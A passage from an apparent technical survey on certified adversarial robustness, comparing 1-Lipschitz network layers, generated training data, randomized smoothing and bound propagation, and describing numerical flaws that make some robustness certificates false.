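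Every network used the loss of Prach and Lampert at temperature 1/4, with an offset for twice the test radius, and trained for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. The networks came in four sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters. For each combination, Prach and colleagues tried 16 random settings of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy on validation images. The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy across the sizes, in per cent at radius 36/255, beside its published CIFAR-10 figure. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10.

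| Layer | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, equal time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 62.6 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 64.4 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.3 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | not tested |
| SLL | 64.8 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 64.0 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 58.3 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.4 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

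SLL has the highest published figure of the seven but comes fourth under equal conditions, while SOC moves from fifth to first. SOC's best network here was the second largest, with roughly 25 million parameters, about as many as the published one, so its gain of 3.7 points comes from the training or the surrounding network rather than from extra parameters. AOL and SLL lose two points or more, probably because their published networks were much larger and too big to train well in a day on one processor. In this comparison too, the largest network was usually not the best, because it completed fewer passes through the data.

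No layer is best in every setting. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall for its accuracy and modest resource needs, and SOC if time and memory are plentiful, since SOC takes about three times as long to train as a standard convolution. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. They noticed that layers that add their input to their output (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the others, and that BCOP and Cayley, which neither do this nor start training as the identity, did worst. This pattern is only a rough guide, because it comes from seven layers and AOL beats SLL on three of the four datasets.

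Lai and colleagues ran a similar test with more recent components, changing only the convolutional layers and keeping LiResNet's architecture, their own annealing loss and the generated images. Their layer, BRO, computes I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves directions at right angles to them unchanged. The formula is exact, so it needs no series or Newton steps. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, certified accuracy was 78.3% with BRO, 78.2% with SOC, 78.1% with LiResNet's original layers, 77.7% with Cayley, 76.8% with SLL and 76.4% with LOT. Because of memory limits, they used only six Cayley layers and two LOT layers, compared with twelve of each other type.

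The 2021 Cayley layer is 0.6 points behind BRO when everything else is the same, but the published Cayley network is nine points behind BRONet. Most of the nine-point gap must therefore come from the architecture and the training.

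## Why is clean accuracy still lower, and what raises it?

A small conventional network with no Lipschitz constraint classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The best certifiable network trained only on the original training images reaches 85.0%, and most are nearer 80%. Researchers have attributed the gap to networks too weak to fit the data, losses that give up accuracy for margin, and a training set too small to learn robustness from. All three contribute, and which one matters most depends on the amount of training data.

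### What the constraint alone costs

If the classes are separated, a 1-Lipschitz function can classify every image correctly. One such function is the signed distance to a boundary between the classes, and a network only has to approximate it.

*Pay attention to your loss* proves that an error-free network exists in this case. The proof relies on a theorem by Anil and colleagues that norm-limited networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz score on a bounded region. The theorem puts no limit on the network's size. It also requires every weight matrix after the first layer to have absolute row sums of at most 1, which orthogonal matrices often exceed. Brau and colleagues know of such approximation results only for a single score, not for a list of class scores.

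Training experiments give better evidence. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the loss. They divided each image's logits by s + t, where s is the standard deviation of those logits and t is a setting, then applied an offset and the cross-entropy. At t = 0 the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so an image with a hundredth of another's margin can have the same loss. With a larger t, small margins raise the loss.

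| Setting | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 1/10 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The constrained architecture therefore comes within about a point of the conventional network's clean accuracy when training does not reward a margin. Training for a margin loses the other 16 points, and no value of t gave good results on both measures.

### Why a margin is hard to learn

People recognise pictures accurately despite small changes, so accuracy and robustness must be compatible for most images. Prach and Lampert argue that the difficulty is learning an accurate and robust classifier from limited data, and they prove that this can be extremely difficult.

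For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses inputs of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label, so a classifier that reads only that number makes no mistakes without an attack. But an attacker can set the last number to zero, and the classifier must then predict the label from the first 22. The training set contains at most 1.2% of their combinations, and on the rest no learning algorithm does better than chance when averaged over all possible rules. Every algorithm's average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

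Real images may not be as difficult as this construction. To see how closely CIFAR-10 resembles it, Prach and Lampert split the dataset into principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained a conventional network and a 1-Lipschitz network on parts of the data. All figures are percentages, and certified accuracy is at radius 36/255.

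| Components kept | Share of variance | Conventional, test | Certified, training | Certified, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Two results resemble the construction. A conventional network can reach 85% accuracy using only the faint components 513–3,072, but the Lipschitz network does no better than chance on them because the differences are too small to give a margin. The 16 strongest components have the opposite problem, since a network can use them to certify most training pictures but few new ones.

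The faint components can't explain most of the shortfall, however. Without them, the conventional network still reaches 91%, and certified accuracy barely changes. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the first 512 components, though many of those are weak too. Components 17 to 512 together account for only 26% of the variance.

### Do the networks underfit?

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) observed that LiResNet stopped improving beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, even though it still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that any looseness in each block's Lipschitz bound compounds with depth, which regularises a deep network too heavily for it to use its parameters.

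To address this, they added capacity after the convolutions, in fully connected layers, which have millions of parameters but take little computation. Such layers tend to overfit in a conventional network. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) at 36/255 after each change. Every row includes generated images in the training data.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | 70.0 | 41.5 |
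| With 8 fully connected layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| With orthogonal weights in the layers joining them to the convolutions | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| With orthogonal residual weights in the 8 layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| With better generated pictures | 78.1 | 50.1 |

Clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.5% to 62.1% on CIFAR-100 over the whole sequence. On CIFAR-10, architectural changes account for most of the 8.1-point gain that people often credit to generated data, since 5.6 points came before that data was introduced.

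The orthogonal residual layer, CHORD, starts from a matrix A, the sum of the identity and a free matrix. The Cholesky decomposition finds a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = AAᵀ, and L⁻¹A is then orthogonal because L⁻¹AAᵀL⁻ᵀ = I. CHORD matched the accuracy of the matrix exponential and took 32.4 seconds per pass through the data instead of 51.2.

Parameter count explains only part of the improvement. Going from eight to sixteen fully connected layers added only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and blocks that mix information across all image positions added at most 0.3. Making the weights orthogonal added 2.2 points without adding parameters, presumably because it makes training work better.

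Prach and Lampert object that capacity is "not the current bottleneck". They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, for 3,000 epochs with a large offset and no data augmentation. Both fitted the training set robustly, and the fully connected network was certifiably correct on almost all of it even at radius 1, but its certified accuracy on unseen images was far lower.

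The two findings are compatible because a network may be able to memorise 50,000 fixed images in 3,000 epochs and still underfit when augmentation and generated images keep supplying new ones. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once the training set is much larger.

### Doubling the training set

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets so that every network took the same number of training steps. Each doubling of the subset size added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Training longer on a fixed set helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

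The same experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggests that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as training data increases. It stays near chance with very little data, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images, and flattens as it nears 100%. After long training, the convolutional and fully connected networks certified about the same number of images, although convolutions greatly improve conventional classifiers.

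Prach and Lampert don't know why the middle stretch is straight, but they offer two possible explanations. If a prediction depends on the k nearest training pictures, the n-th picture has about a k/n chance of being one of them. Going from n pictures to 2n then adds about k · ln 2 useful ones, whatever n is. Alternatively, accuracy may depend on the distance to the nearest training picture, which falls roughly linearly with log n over the range they studied. From those distances they estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions. Bringing the typical nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1 would then take at least 10³¹ pictures, so collecting more data will not be enough.

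### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a network becomes more robust on its training images while its robustness on new images falls. Researchers first described it in adversarial training, where accuracy under attack can fall late in training. In Lipschitz networks, the usual sign is that clean accuracy keeps rising as the model grows while certified accuracy falls.

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt network had higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but certified fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting. The pattern alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because lowering the temperature of the loss also raises clean accuracy and reduces certified accuracy at large radii, without any memorising. Certified accuracy on the training images would distinguish the two explanations. The effect of extra data does support overfitting.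 With generated images added to the training data, doubling the size of the larger LipNeXt raised both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii.

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues removed dropout, the random deletion of numbers during training, from the ℓ∞ network SortNet. Clean accuracy rose from 53.4% to 56.1%, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 39.7% to 37.4%, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 4.2 to 12.9 points. Training for twice as long lowered certified accuracy by another point.

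Stopping training early would have helped these networks little. In an earlier version of the study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl and colleagues compared the best and last training epochs, and certified accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point on average for every type of network. They concluded that robust overfitting was not an issue for these methods. That holds for overfitting over the course of training, but their SortNet results show that a more flexible network can still overfit.

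### Generated training pictures

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed that adversarial training improves with images from a generative model trained only on the original training set. Altstidl and colleagues tested the same idea on four kinds of Lipschitz network, using images from a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. In each pass, 70% of the images were generated and 30% were real, with the total unchanged. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent for the longest training runs.

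| Network | Norm and radius | Original pictures | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, largest | ℓ2, 36/255 | 76.6 / 64.4 | 81.4 / 69.1 |
| LiResNet, largest | ℓ2, 36/255 | 79.3 / 65.2 | 80.3 / 68.1 |
| Distance network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 37.5 |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8 / 36.5 | 54.8 / 41.8 |

Certified accuracy rose by 2.9 to 5.3 points, and clean accuracy rose noticeably in two of the four networks. SortNet's gain looks larger than it is, because SortNet with dropout already certified 39.7% without extra images. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn that a different random seed can shift a result by 0.5 to 1 point.

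Adding generated images stopped helping at about one million. Brau and colleagues describe certified accuracy as rising steadily with the number of generated images, but in these experiments five or ten million did not do consistently better than one million. Going from 50,000 images to about a million is 4.4 doublings, for which Prach and Lampert's trend would predict a gain of 22 points. Evidently, either generated images help much less than real ones or the networks are too small to use them. With adversarial training, by contrast, Gowal and colleagues still gained about 2.5 points between one million and 100 million images.

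The generator learned from the same 50,000 originals, so it isn't obvious why its pictures help. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy improved more when the generated pictures did more to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, so they think the pictures help by reducing overfitting. With a million pictures that gap almost disappeared, and further improvement came mainly from longer training and larger networks.

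Hu, Leino and colleagues think that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and images near the decision boundary, and adding easier images reduces their share of the training data, which leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. Their final network certified 69.2% of CIFAR-10 when trained only on real images, 75.4% when trained only on generated ones, and 78.1% when trained on three generated images for every real one.

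Their pipeline used some outside knowledge, because it discarded the 20% of generated images that least matched their intended labels according to a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. This filter added about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and just over one point on CIFAR-100.

### What remains of the gap

With generated training images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about a point below the conventional network's 94%. Its certified accuracy is still 11 points lower than its clean accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and 37 points lower at 108/255.

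The gap in clean accuracy is much wider on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the same LipNeXt reaches 63.6%, while the classifier that Hu, Leino and colleagues used as a filter reaches 86% with the help of outside images. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, while a conventional network trained by Serrurier and colleagues reached 75%. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class as CIFAR-10, which fits the data explanation. On ImageNet, capacity and the required margin matter too, since LipNeXt's clean accuracy rises with its size and falls sharply with a larger training radius.

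Robustness is also hard to achieve without a Lipschitz constraint. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The scaling law fitted in that work predicts that this accuracy would level off at about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach.

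## What does certification cost beside bound propagation and randomized smoothing?

A Lipschitz certificate takes very little computation at prediction time, because L depends on the weights, not the image. After training, a program runs power iteration to convergence once per layer and stores L or the class-pair constants. For each new image, it evaluates the network and compares the gap between the top two logits with √2 · L · ε. Bound propagation and randomized smoothing repeat a much larger calculation for every image, but they can certify networks that have no Lipschitz constraint.

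### Bound propagation

Bound propagation pushes the whole set of allowed perturbations through the network and checks whether any rival class could overtake the predicted one. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron, like the boxes in local Lipschitz bounds, and takes about as much work as two forward passes. But intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both equal an input between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2. Tighter versions carry linear functions of the input, so they get 0. A ReLU whose input can have either sign isn't linear, so these versions enclose it between two straight lines. For an input between −1 and 2, the upper line allows an output of 2/3 at zero, where the true output is 0, and such gaps accumulate over the layers.

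If the bounds are inconclusive for an image, a verifier can split the problem at one ReLU into cases with negative and positive input, which removes the relaxation error at that neuron. Splitting at k neurons creates up to 2^k cases. The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the network, the tightness of the relaxation and the number of neurons whose input could have either sign.

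α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with such splitting on graphics processors. It won the 2025 verification contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet tasks used networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allowed 100 seconds per picture. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both tasks, had already removed the pictures that plain linear bounds could verify, so 100 seconds is a limit for hard cases and not a typical time. If all 10,000 pictures of a test set ran to that limit, verification would take 11.6 days. The same team's task for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures with vision transformers used two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. A seventh contest followed in 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on it in *The 7th International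 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input number, and the smoothed classifier returns the class A that the network predicts most often under this noise. A program can't compute the probability p_A of that class exactly for a neural network, so it estimates p_A by sampling, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The program guesses A from a small batch of noisy copies of the input, then typically classifies another 10,000 to 100,000 copies and counts how many the network assigns to A. From this count it computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. If the bound is at most ½, the program abstains. Otherwise it certifies the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound), where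 Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The number of copies determines the computation time. The table shows what smoothing can certify with different numbers of copies at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. The times are scaled down from the 123.5 seconds that Lin and colleagues measured for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture.

| Noisy copies | Time per picture | Radius if 90% vote for A | Radius if all vote for A |
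|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 s | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 s | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 12 s | 0.62 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 124 s | 0.63 | 1.91 |

The 90% column uses the normal approximation that *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies to the same question. For this picture, 1,000 copies give almost 90% of the radius 100,000 give. Large radii need more copies because the bound on p_A must be close to 1. A radius of 1 at σ = 0.5 requires a bound of 0.977, which takes at least 301 copies even if they all agree.

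The base network must also classify noisy inputs accurately. At σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues found that smoothing networks trained without noise gave 8.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% and 56.5% for networks trained with noise.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

The smoothing radius also follows from the margin argument. For any base network, the probit of a smoothed class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in ℓ2:

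1. Move the input in a direction of length 1, and let Z be the noise in that direction divided by σ. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that p_A changes at the rate E[h · Z]/σ, where h is 1 if the network returns A on the noisy copy and 0 otherwise.
2. The network returns A on a share p_A of the noise. E[h · Z] is largest if these are the copies with the largest Z, and it then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density.
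3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_A is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)). By the chain rule, Φ⁻¹(p_A) therefore changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

Now treat s_A = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and s_B = Φ⁻¹(p_B) as logits, where B is the runner-up. Each can move by ‖δ‖₂/σ, so the lead can shrink by twice that, and the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It is the formula for classes with separate Lipschitz networks, M/(2L), with L = 1/σ. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the lead M is at least 2 · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which gives the simpler lower bound σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) on the radius.

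The margin between probits certifies a larger radius than the margin between raw probabilities, which have a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 with probits and 0.50 with raw probabilities. The probit version is exact for a linear two-class network, because an input at distance d from the boundary has p_A = Φ(d/σ) and the formula returns d.

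Smoothing gives any network a known Lipschitz constant without changing its weights, so it works on transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no Lipschitz-bounded transformer certified at comparable radii. But the smoothed scores have no formula, so every evaluation requires sampling.

### Timing the methods on one test set

Leino and colleagues timed four methods on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, using networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

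| Method | Time for the test set | Memory per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz bound with abstain class | 0.4 s | 1.8 MB |
| Box constraint propagation | 5.8 s | 19.1 MB |
| Convex relaxation | 2,515.6 s | 1,437.5 MB |
| Randomized smoothing | 36,845.5 s | 19.8 MB |

Smoothing took over ten hours, about 3.7 seconds per image, while the global Lipschitz method took 40 microseconds per image. Box constraint propagation is slower because it computes a new local bound for every image. Computing that bound also takes memory, which limits how many images a processor can handle at once. The convex relaxation ran on a different graphics card for software reasons, but the change in hardware can't explain a 6,000-fold difference.

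Standard smoothing is still slow on faster hardware, partly because researchers now apply it to larger networks. Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on an A100 GPU. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds each. LipNeXt's training speed implies that its two-billion-parameter version could certify the same images in under six GPU-minutes, since certification needs no backward pass.

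The gap matters most on small devices, which can't process many noisy copies of an image in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, smoothing took 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with SqueezeNet, a small network. A single forward pass of that network takes about 7 milliseconds.

### Faster smoothing

Some variants of randomized smoothing save time by drawing fewer noisy copies of each picture. A 2024 method by Voracek does this with tighter confidence intervals and confidence sequences. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut the time per picture from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, and its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary smoothing at every radius. This is the most convincing speed-up in the comparison because it keeps the original guarantee.

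Other variants predict the vote's result instead of taking the vote. One trains a second network to predict the vote counts and takes 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, but preparing its training data took 180 to 190 hours, and Lin and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee. *RRISE* also trains such a network, then uses conformal calibration, which measures the network's errors on held-out examples and corrects for them. Conformal guarantees hold on average over inputs like the held-out examples, but an attacker's inputs may differ from them.

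Lin and colleagues' own method approximates the effect of noise with a formula and draws its samples from that approximation. It takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet, and Lin and colleagues report certifying 75.2% and 46.5% of pictures at radius 1. These are not certificates in the usual sense, because the confidence interval covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples but not the error of the approximation. The method's 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also cannot be the accuracy of the actual vote under noise, since the network was trained without noise and ordinary smoothing of such a network gave 8.4%.

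### What training costs

Lipschitz networks need more training than conventional ones, but less than networks trained with the other deterministic methods. Leino and colleagues measured these costs on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Time per pass | Passes | Total | Memory per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.8 s | 115 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 MB |
| Abstain class | 6.9 s | 800 | 1.5 hours | 3.6 MB |
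| Box constraint propagation | 47.5 s | 200 | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB |
| Convex relaxation | 516.8 s | 60 | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB |

The Lipschitz network takes about four times as long per pass as the conventional one, and most of the remaining difference comes from the number of passes. On Tiny-ImageNet, box constraint propagation needed 799 seconds per pass and 715 MB per image, compared with 40 seconds and 10 MB for the abstain class. Randomized smoothing takes the least compute to train, because it needs only ordinary training on noisy images, but the most to certify.

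In networks with 1-Lipschitz layers, the main extra computation is turning free parameters into valid weights at every training step. Prach and colleagues worked out how this computation grows with the number of channels, and how much remains at test time, when the finished weights can be stored.

| Layer | Extra training work grows with | Work per picture at test time |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, BCOP | cube of the channels | one convolution |
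| SLL | cube of the channels | two convolutions |
| CPL | square of the channels | two convolutions |
| SOC | square of the channels | a series of up to 12 terms |
| Cayley, LOT | cube of the channels, times the picture's area | Fourier transforms and matrix products |

Doubling the channels multiplies the work of a standard convolution by four, but multiplies work that grows cubically with channels by eight. The work in one forward pass therefore depends on the type of layer. SOC needs the most computation at test time because it applies its series to every image and can't store the result as a single filter. Its dozen convolutions per layer still take far less computation than the 100,000 full passes of randomized smoothing.

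LipNeXt avoids most of this computation by updating orthogonal matrices directly. In the ImageNet timings of Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass with one billion parameters and 17.8 minutes with two billion. BRONet took 10.5 minutes, and LiResNet, which runs power iteration on every block, took 5.3 minutes with only 51 million parameters. Per parameter, LipNeXt trains about 12 times as fast as LiResNet and 14 times as fast as BRONet, partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic.

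### Accuracy against smoothing

On ImageNet, randomized smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz networks do. The smoothing results at radius 1 come from Lin and colleagues' comparison, which used noise with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image.

| Method | Clean | Certified, radius 1 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | one forward pass |
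| Smoothing, 2019 method | 56.5% | 34.6% | 123.5 s |
| Smoothing, several networks combined (2022) | 61.2% | 39.6% | 120.3 s |
| Smoothing, asymmetric noise (2025) | 65.3% | 50.1% | 121.6 s |

The last row uses noise whose strength varies across input coordinates, which certifies an ellipsoid. Its figure is comparable with the others only if it uses the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the ellipsoid, which the weakest noise determines. Even without that row, smoothing leads by 12 to 17 points. The comparison omits methods that use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Prach and colleagues describe these methods as reaching state-of-the-art robustness, so the lead is probably larger.

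Smoothing also certifies more images at the small radius that favours Lipschitz methods. The 2019 method certifies 52.7% of ImageNet at radius 0.25, so it certifies at least that share at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

On CIFAR-10, the order is different. In the same table, the 2019 method certifies between 51.8% and 58.4% at radius 36/255, and the combined networks certify between 60.1% and 64.7%. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% without generated training images. Noise weaker than σ = 0.5 would suit this radius better and would narrow the gap. At radius 1, the combined networks certify 29.5%, and the smallest AOL network reached 30.8% when Prach and Lampert trained it with a large offset. The asymmetric-noise method is again far ahead, at 74.0%, with the same caveat.

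Lipschitz networks were already competitive with randomized smoothing on small images in 2021. Leino and colleagues write that smoothing typically certifies more, but each method won two of their four tests. Smoothing led by 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 on MNIST at radius 0.3. The Lipschitz network, which has an abstain class, led by 3.7 points on MNIST at radius 1.58 and by 5.5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

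Smoothing results are also less precise because, as Hu and colleagues point out, certification usually takes too much computation to test more than 1,000 images. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images, compared with 1.4 for the full CIFAR-10 test set.

### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic, so it always holds if L is a valid bound. A smoothing certificate can fail by chance, if the classifier labels the noisy copies A more often than p_A warrants and the reported radius is therefore too large. At the usual setting, the probability of this is at most 0.1% per picture, so on average at most ten of 10,000 certificates rest on an overestimate. An overestimate invalidates the proof, but there may still be no adversarial example within the radius.

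Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and add that lowering it takes many more copies. When the vote is clear, though, the increase is modest, because the number of copies grows only logarithmically as the error probability falls. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1 takes at least 301 unanimous copies at an error rate of one in a thousand and 601 at one in a million.

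The smoothing theorem also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system votes over a finite number of noise samples. If an attacker alters a certified picture within the certified radius, the ideal vote still returns the same class, but its lead may shrink so much that the finite vote returns another class or abstains.

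## When can a Lipschitz certificate be wrong or beside the point?

The certified radius M/(√2 · L) is proven only if L is at least the network's true Lipschitz constant and the deployed network computes the function the proof describes. Researchers have found programs that violate each condition. Others accept the proof but question how much security a guarantee about small ℓp changes can provide.

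### Spectral norms that come out too small

Because power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, stopping it early inflates the certified radius. For example, a two-class linear classifier may have a weight matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The matrix doubles the direction (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so L = 2, and an input with a logit margin of 1.5 lies exactly 0.530 from the decision boundary. If power iteration starts from (1, 0), an equal mix of the two directions, and stops at its first estimate, 1.581, the program certifies a radius of 0.671, but a perturbation of length 0.6 along (−1, 1) changes the label.

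| Step | Power iteration | Certified radius | Gram iteration | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.581 | 0.671 | 2.236 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 1.955 | 0.542 | 2.031 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 1.997 | 0.531 | 2.001 | 0.530 |

Small underestimates of the layer norms compound across layers. If every norm in a 20-layer network is estimated 1% too low, the product is 18% too low and the radius is 22% too large. Power iteration can also fail without any sign of error. Tobler et al. point out that it may never converge to the right value if the starting vector is orthogonal to the direction the layer stretches most.

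Gram iteration, in the right half of the table, approaches the norm from above, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced it for convolutions. It combines two facts:

- The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W.
- The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm.

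Each round replaces the matrix A with AᵀA. After n rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm and takes its square root n times. For a matrix with r non-zero singular values, the result overestimates the spectral norm by a factor of at most r^(1/2^(n+1)). With r = 512, this bound is 22.6 before the first round and 1.0008 after twelve.

A singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a layer's spectral norm directly. For a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the SVD is computed on 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows. Brau and colleagues note that the SVD is usually too slow to repeat during training, but it only has to be computed once for a finished network. Many networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, and *Spectral Norm of Convolutional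 Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) covers both cases.

### Errors in a published certifier

Tobler et al. examined the code that Leino and colleagues released with their globally robust networks, which return an abstain class when the Lipschitz bound can't certify a prediction. They found three flaws that produce false certificates:

- When power iteration rescales its vector, the code first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with very small weights, this addition is large enough to lower the estimate. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094.
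- The abstain logit should ignore only the predicted class, but the code also ignores every class tied with it. This is why it certifies outputs whose logits are all equal, and it does so at any radius.
- With still smaller weights, rounding turns the computed Lipschitz constants into exactly 0, and the code certifies everything.

To show how serious the first flaw is, Tobler et al. rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% clean accuracy, without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constants. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at ε = 1.58, where the best network of Leino et al. had reached 62.8%. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so at least 86% of the certificates were false.

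Tobler et al. wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. Their program computes class-pair bounds once by Gram iteration, then compares each output's margins with them. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. To keep the fractions from growing too long, it cuts the entries to 16 decimal places after each iteration, measures the error and adds it to the bound. They compared both programs on networks trained with Leino et al.'s method for certification. The table gives the share of test images that each program certified.

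| Dataset | ε | Original code | Verified program | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

The flaws change almost nothing on these networks, so they are no reason to distrust the published accuracies of such networks. They matter when someone else supplies the network, because that person may have chosen weights that exploit them. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network had just 57.7% clean accuracy.

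Rounding can also cause errors in the final step, when the certifier computes the radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside certified radii even for linear classifiers, whose certificates are exact in theory. The paper proposes interval arithmetic that rounds outwards to prevent these errors.

### Networks that round

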